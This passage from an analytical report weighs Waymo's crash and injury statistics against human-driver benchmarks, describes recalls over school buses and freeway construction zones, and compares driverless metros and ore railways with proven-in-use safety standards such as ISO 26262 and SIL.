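Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* describes a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo that covered 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Compared only with drivers of recent cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

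*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. This didn't require mileage data, so the study could include every operator that reports to NHTSA. The share of crashes involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share in which one car turns across another's path was also much smaller. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind. These results are consistent with the other studies, but the mix of crash types doesn't show how often either group crashes.

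### What the record can support about deaths

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American traffic death rate since 2014 at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 271.3 million miles of human driving would result in three or four deaths. But the rate includes freeways and rural roads, and it counts deaths rather than vehicles involved.

The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. Human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in about 222 billion miles on city streets, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in fatal crashes six times over the distance Waymo drove.

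Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash through 2024, but at least two happened in 2025. In January, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In September, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo and was then hit by another car. Waymo's software doesn't seem to have caused either crash, but both have to be counted because the human benchmark also includes drivers who didn't cause their crashes.

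If Waymo's cars were exactly as likely as human drivers to be in a fatal crash, they would have two or fewer fatal crashes in this distance about 6% of the time. The record therefore falls just short of showing, at 95% confidence, that they are less likely to be in one. Reaching about 286 million miles without a third fatal crash would have been enough, and the fleet was adding nearly 17 million miles a month. Showing that the cars have at most half the human rate would take about 570 million miles with still only two fatal crashes.

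These figures are rough because IIHS's benchmark doesn't match Waymo's mix of cities. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't publish them separately. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but RAND's figure applies only if there were no deaths.

The record provides strong evidence of fewer injury crashes on these streets and good evidence of fewer serious ones. The result on deaths is encouraging but inconclusive.

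### Objections to the comparison

The human crash rates used as Waymo's benchmark include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. This is a reasonable answer for public health. A safety case may need a stricter comparison, but if attentive drivers had half the average injury crash rate, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs.

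Many of the cars are empty, so a crash can't hurt anyone inside them. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in their sample had no occupants. Jang calculated that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often crashes of driverless and human-driven cars cause injury. Waymo's best reply is that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and its airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as its injury crashes. Empty cars therefore can't explain most of the improvement.

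Waymo pools the miles driven by every software release since it began driverless service. It argues that recent miles dominate the total and that splitting the total by version would leave too little data for each. Pooling works well for measuring the service's record so far, but not for approving the latest version. Waymo relies on separate tests to approve each release.

**The record covers only selected roads and weather.** Critics cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo matches its benchmark to the same areas, so the comparison is fair for those areas. But Waymo acknowledges that none of these cities gets much snow, and its published comparison leaves out freeways. A railway with snowy lines would learn nothing about snow from any number of these miles.

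Waymo's cars can ask a remote worker about a confusing situation. Waymo says that this has always been part of the design and that an outside audit found it in line with good practice. Waymo's operating record therefore reflects the work of both the software and the remote staff. A company that used the same software with fewer or less experienced staff couldn't assume the same results.

**The company supplies the data.** Waymo must report crashes by law, and anyone can download the reports and check its crash counts. It reports mileage voluntarily, and IIHS had to take those figures on trust. Companies also write the accounts of their own crashes. When Jang had a language model read these accounts, it recognised only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the damage showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. Even when told to consider only where the vehicles touched, the model tended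 to follow the company's wording. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by using the form's standard fields, such as injuries and airbags, as Waymo's own comparison mostly does.

### Faults that appeared only in service

*Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (Yarin and Anand, 2026) argues that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything. Waymo's recalls support this, since most concern behaviour that rarely led to a collision.

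NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, passing close to children getting off. By then Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars could start moving again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB.

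The recall covered software releases from 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. NHTSA reported that the fleet drove two million miles a week, which comes to about 22 million miles over those 11 weeks. None of the violations caused a reported collision, so they did not show up in Waymo's crash comparison.

Waymo said it had finished installing the corrected software on 17 November 2025. The NTSB is investigating further incidents in Austin, including two in January 2026. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked, as Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Most of the known incidents happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record, an online registry. This may be because the period since the fix is much longer,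 the fleet has grown, and people were watching for violations. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars meet a stopped school bus and what share of those buses they pass.

Closed freeway lanes caused a similar problem:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car enters a construction zone near Phoenix |
| 19 April | Cars enter construction zones near Phoenix five times |
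| 18 May | Seven cars drive between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall |
| 16 June | Waymo begins updating the software |
| 25 June | Freeway service resumes |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo from its freeways after further incidents |
| Late November | Waymo recalls all 4,488 of its vehicles |

The Washington Times (2026) reported the events of April and May, and *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* gives the dates of the repair. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. All 13 entries into construction zones happened on three days, because every car that passes a closure faces the same problem. Like a storm that hits many trains at once, this clustering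 makes the pooled miles weaker evidence than they seem.

The June repair did not end the problem. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that three Waymos had driven into an active closure on Highway 101. Nobody was hurt. Waymo then stopped using freeways in every market, which *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) described as its second halt in the state that year. The November recalls covered closed freeway lanes and cars that didn't stay stopped when police signalled by hand, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

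NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another gap, in which a Waymo car that detected a flooded lane on a faster road might slow down but not stop. While working on a permanent repair, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. In safety-case terms, it narrowed the operational design domain until it could support the original claim again.

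A crash count also omits the circumstances of each collision. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation, noting that it was drop-off time and that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. In Waymo's statistics this is one injury crash among 183, but for a safety case it matters whether the car should have been driving more slowly around so many children.

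These faults don't contradict the crash figures, because Waymo's cars can injure fewer people than human drivers and still mishandle particular situations. But the school bus problem remained after more than 100 million driverless miles, and the cars still entered construction zones after a recall and repair.

### Other companies' records

No other American operator publishes enough mileage for a comparison like Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 crashes of Cruise cars without a driver that they considered possibly reportable to the police. Cruise gave a figure of roughly 5 million driverless miles in its 2023 recall, which makes the rate about 8 crashes per million miles, more than three times IIHS's human rate for San Francisco. A benchmark weighted towards dense streets would narrow the gap with human drivers and perhaps close it, but Cruise's record would still be worse than Waymo's.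 A good record for one company's learned driver is therefore poor evidence that another company's is safe.

In China, Baidu said in late 2025 that its Apollo Go robotaxis had driven about 140 million kilometres without anyone at the wheel, with one airbag deployment per 10 million kilometres. That is about 0.16 per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.29 if airbags in any vehicle count, and 0.05 if only those in its own vehicles do. Nobody can say which company did better without knowing which definition Baidu used and how often human drivers on the same Chinese streets set off an airbag.

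### Driverless metros and ore trains

Railways have run trains without staff for much longer. Kobe opened a driverless line in 1981 and Lille in 1983, and many cities have followed. The trains' control systems follow fixed rules, as does the train protection system in Erskine and Milburn's design.

Metros mostly keep people off the track with tunnels, viaducts, fences and often platform doors. Where passengers can still fall from a platform, a simple sensor can be enough. Nuremberg's driverless underground uses radio beams across the track, and a train stops if something breaks them. The sensor only has to detect that something is there, without recognising it as a person.

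Driverless trains can fail in unexpected ways even after decades of operation. In June 2019, on a Yokohama line that had run without drivers for about 25 years, a train set off backwards from a terminus and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors. Engineers could trace the fault to that wire and change the design so that a break there would stop the train. They can seldom trace and correct a fault this way when a neural network fails to detect a person.

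Rio Tinto's AutoHaul is closer to an open railway, because its private network of about 1,700 kilometres has level crossings, animals and no continuous fence. Since 2018, its driverless trains have carried iron ore across the Pilbara, a remote part of Western Australia, while controllers in Perth supervise them.

AutoHaul relies on signalling, on warning equipment and cameras at crossings, and on the emptiness of the region, rather than on a learned system that watches the line as a driver would. A loaded train carries about 28,000 tonnes of ore and needs well over a kilometre to stop, so even a driver who saw someone 600 metres ahead couldn't stop in time. That reasoning doesn't apply to a passenger railway, where a lighter train at 100 km/h can stop in 480 metres and a good lookout would save the person. AutoHaul has also had accidents, including one in May 2024 when a train ran into stationary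 wagons near Karratha and derailed.

Driverless metros and AutoHaul show that a railway can run without drivers if it removes or accepts the hazards that drivers watch for. However many hours they run, they provide almost no evidence about whether a neural network can watch for those hazards in a driver's place.

### Trials of learned detection on open lines

Learned obstacle detection on open railways is still limited to prototypes and driver aids. In the Sensors4Rail project, Deutsche Bahn and its partners fitted a Hamburg suburban train with cameras, radar and laser scanners, and demonstrated it in 2021. Israel Railways ordered ten camera systems from Rail Vision in 2023 to warn drivers of obstacles ahead. The Czech EDITA railcar is at the same stage.

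Data are also scarce. In 2023, German researchers released OSDaR23, a public set of labelled recordings from sensors on a train. It contains 45 short sequences, most of which show ordinary track. A railway needs a detector to spot 300 obstacles without a miss just to show that it misses no more than 1% of them.

A driver aid may be the best source of a longer record, because the driver remains responsible and the system can run on every train at once. As with silent running, the railway would have to store the images and have someone check them for anything the system missed.

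### Would any of these systems count as proven in use?

Waymo keeps replacing its driver's software, which alone would disqualify the driver from a proven-in-use argument. ISO 26262 also requires 12 million hours without an incident for ASIL A, its lowest grade, and 120 million for ASIL B. At an average of 15 to 25 mph, Waymo's 271.3 million miles amount to 11 to 18 million hours. The school bus software would have collected about 1 to 1.5 million hours in its 11 weeks.

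A manufacturer could argue that passing a school bus, like misclassifying a person, is not a malfunction under ISO 26262, and so leave it out of the count.

A metro's control system has a better chance of supporting a proven-in-use claim. It can stay the same for years, it runs in nearly constant conditions, and its failures usually leave a trace. Even so, a line with 30 trains, each running 6,500 hours a year, would need about 1,500 years to collect the 300 million failure-free hours for SIL 4. If AutoHaul always had 50 trains moving, it would need nearly 700 years. Railways trust these systems mainly because engineers analysed the design. A metro could more realistically make a proven-in-use claim for one unchanged component with a modest target, such as a sensor in a SIL 1 function.

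Waymo could try the same with a frozen release. At its 2026 pace and an average speed of 25 mph, the fleet would collect 3 million hours, the minimum for the upper limit of SIL 2, in four and a half months. But Waymo couldn't change the software during that time. If the cars started driving into construction zones in the second month, the company would have to leave the fault in place or lose the hours collected so far.
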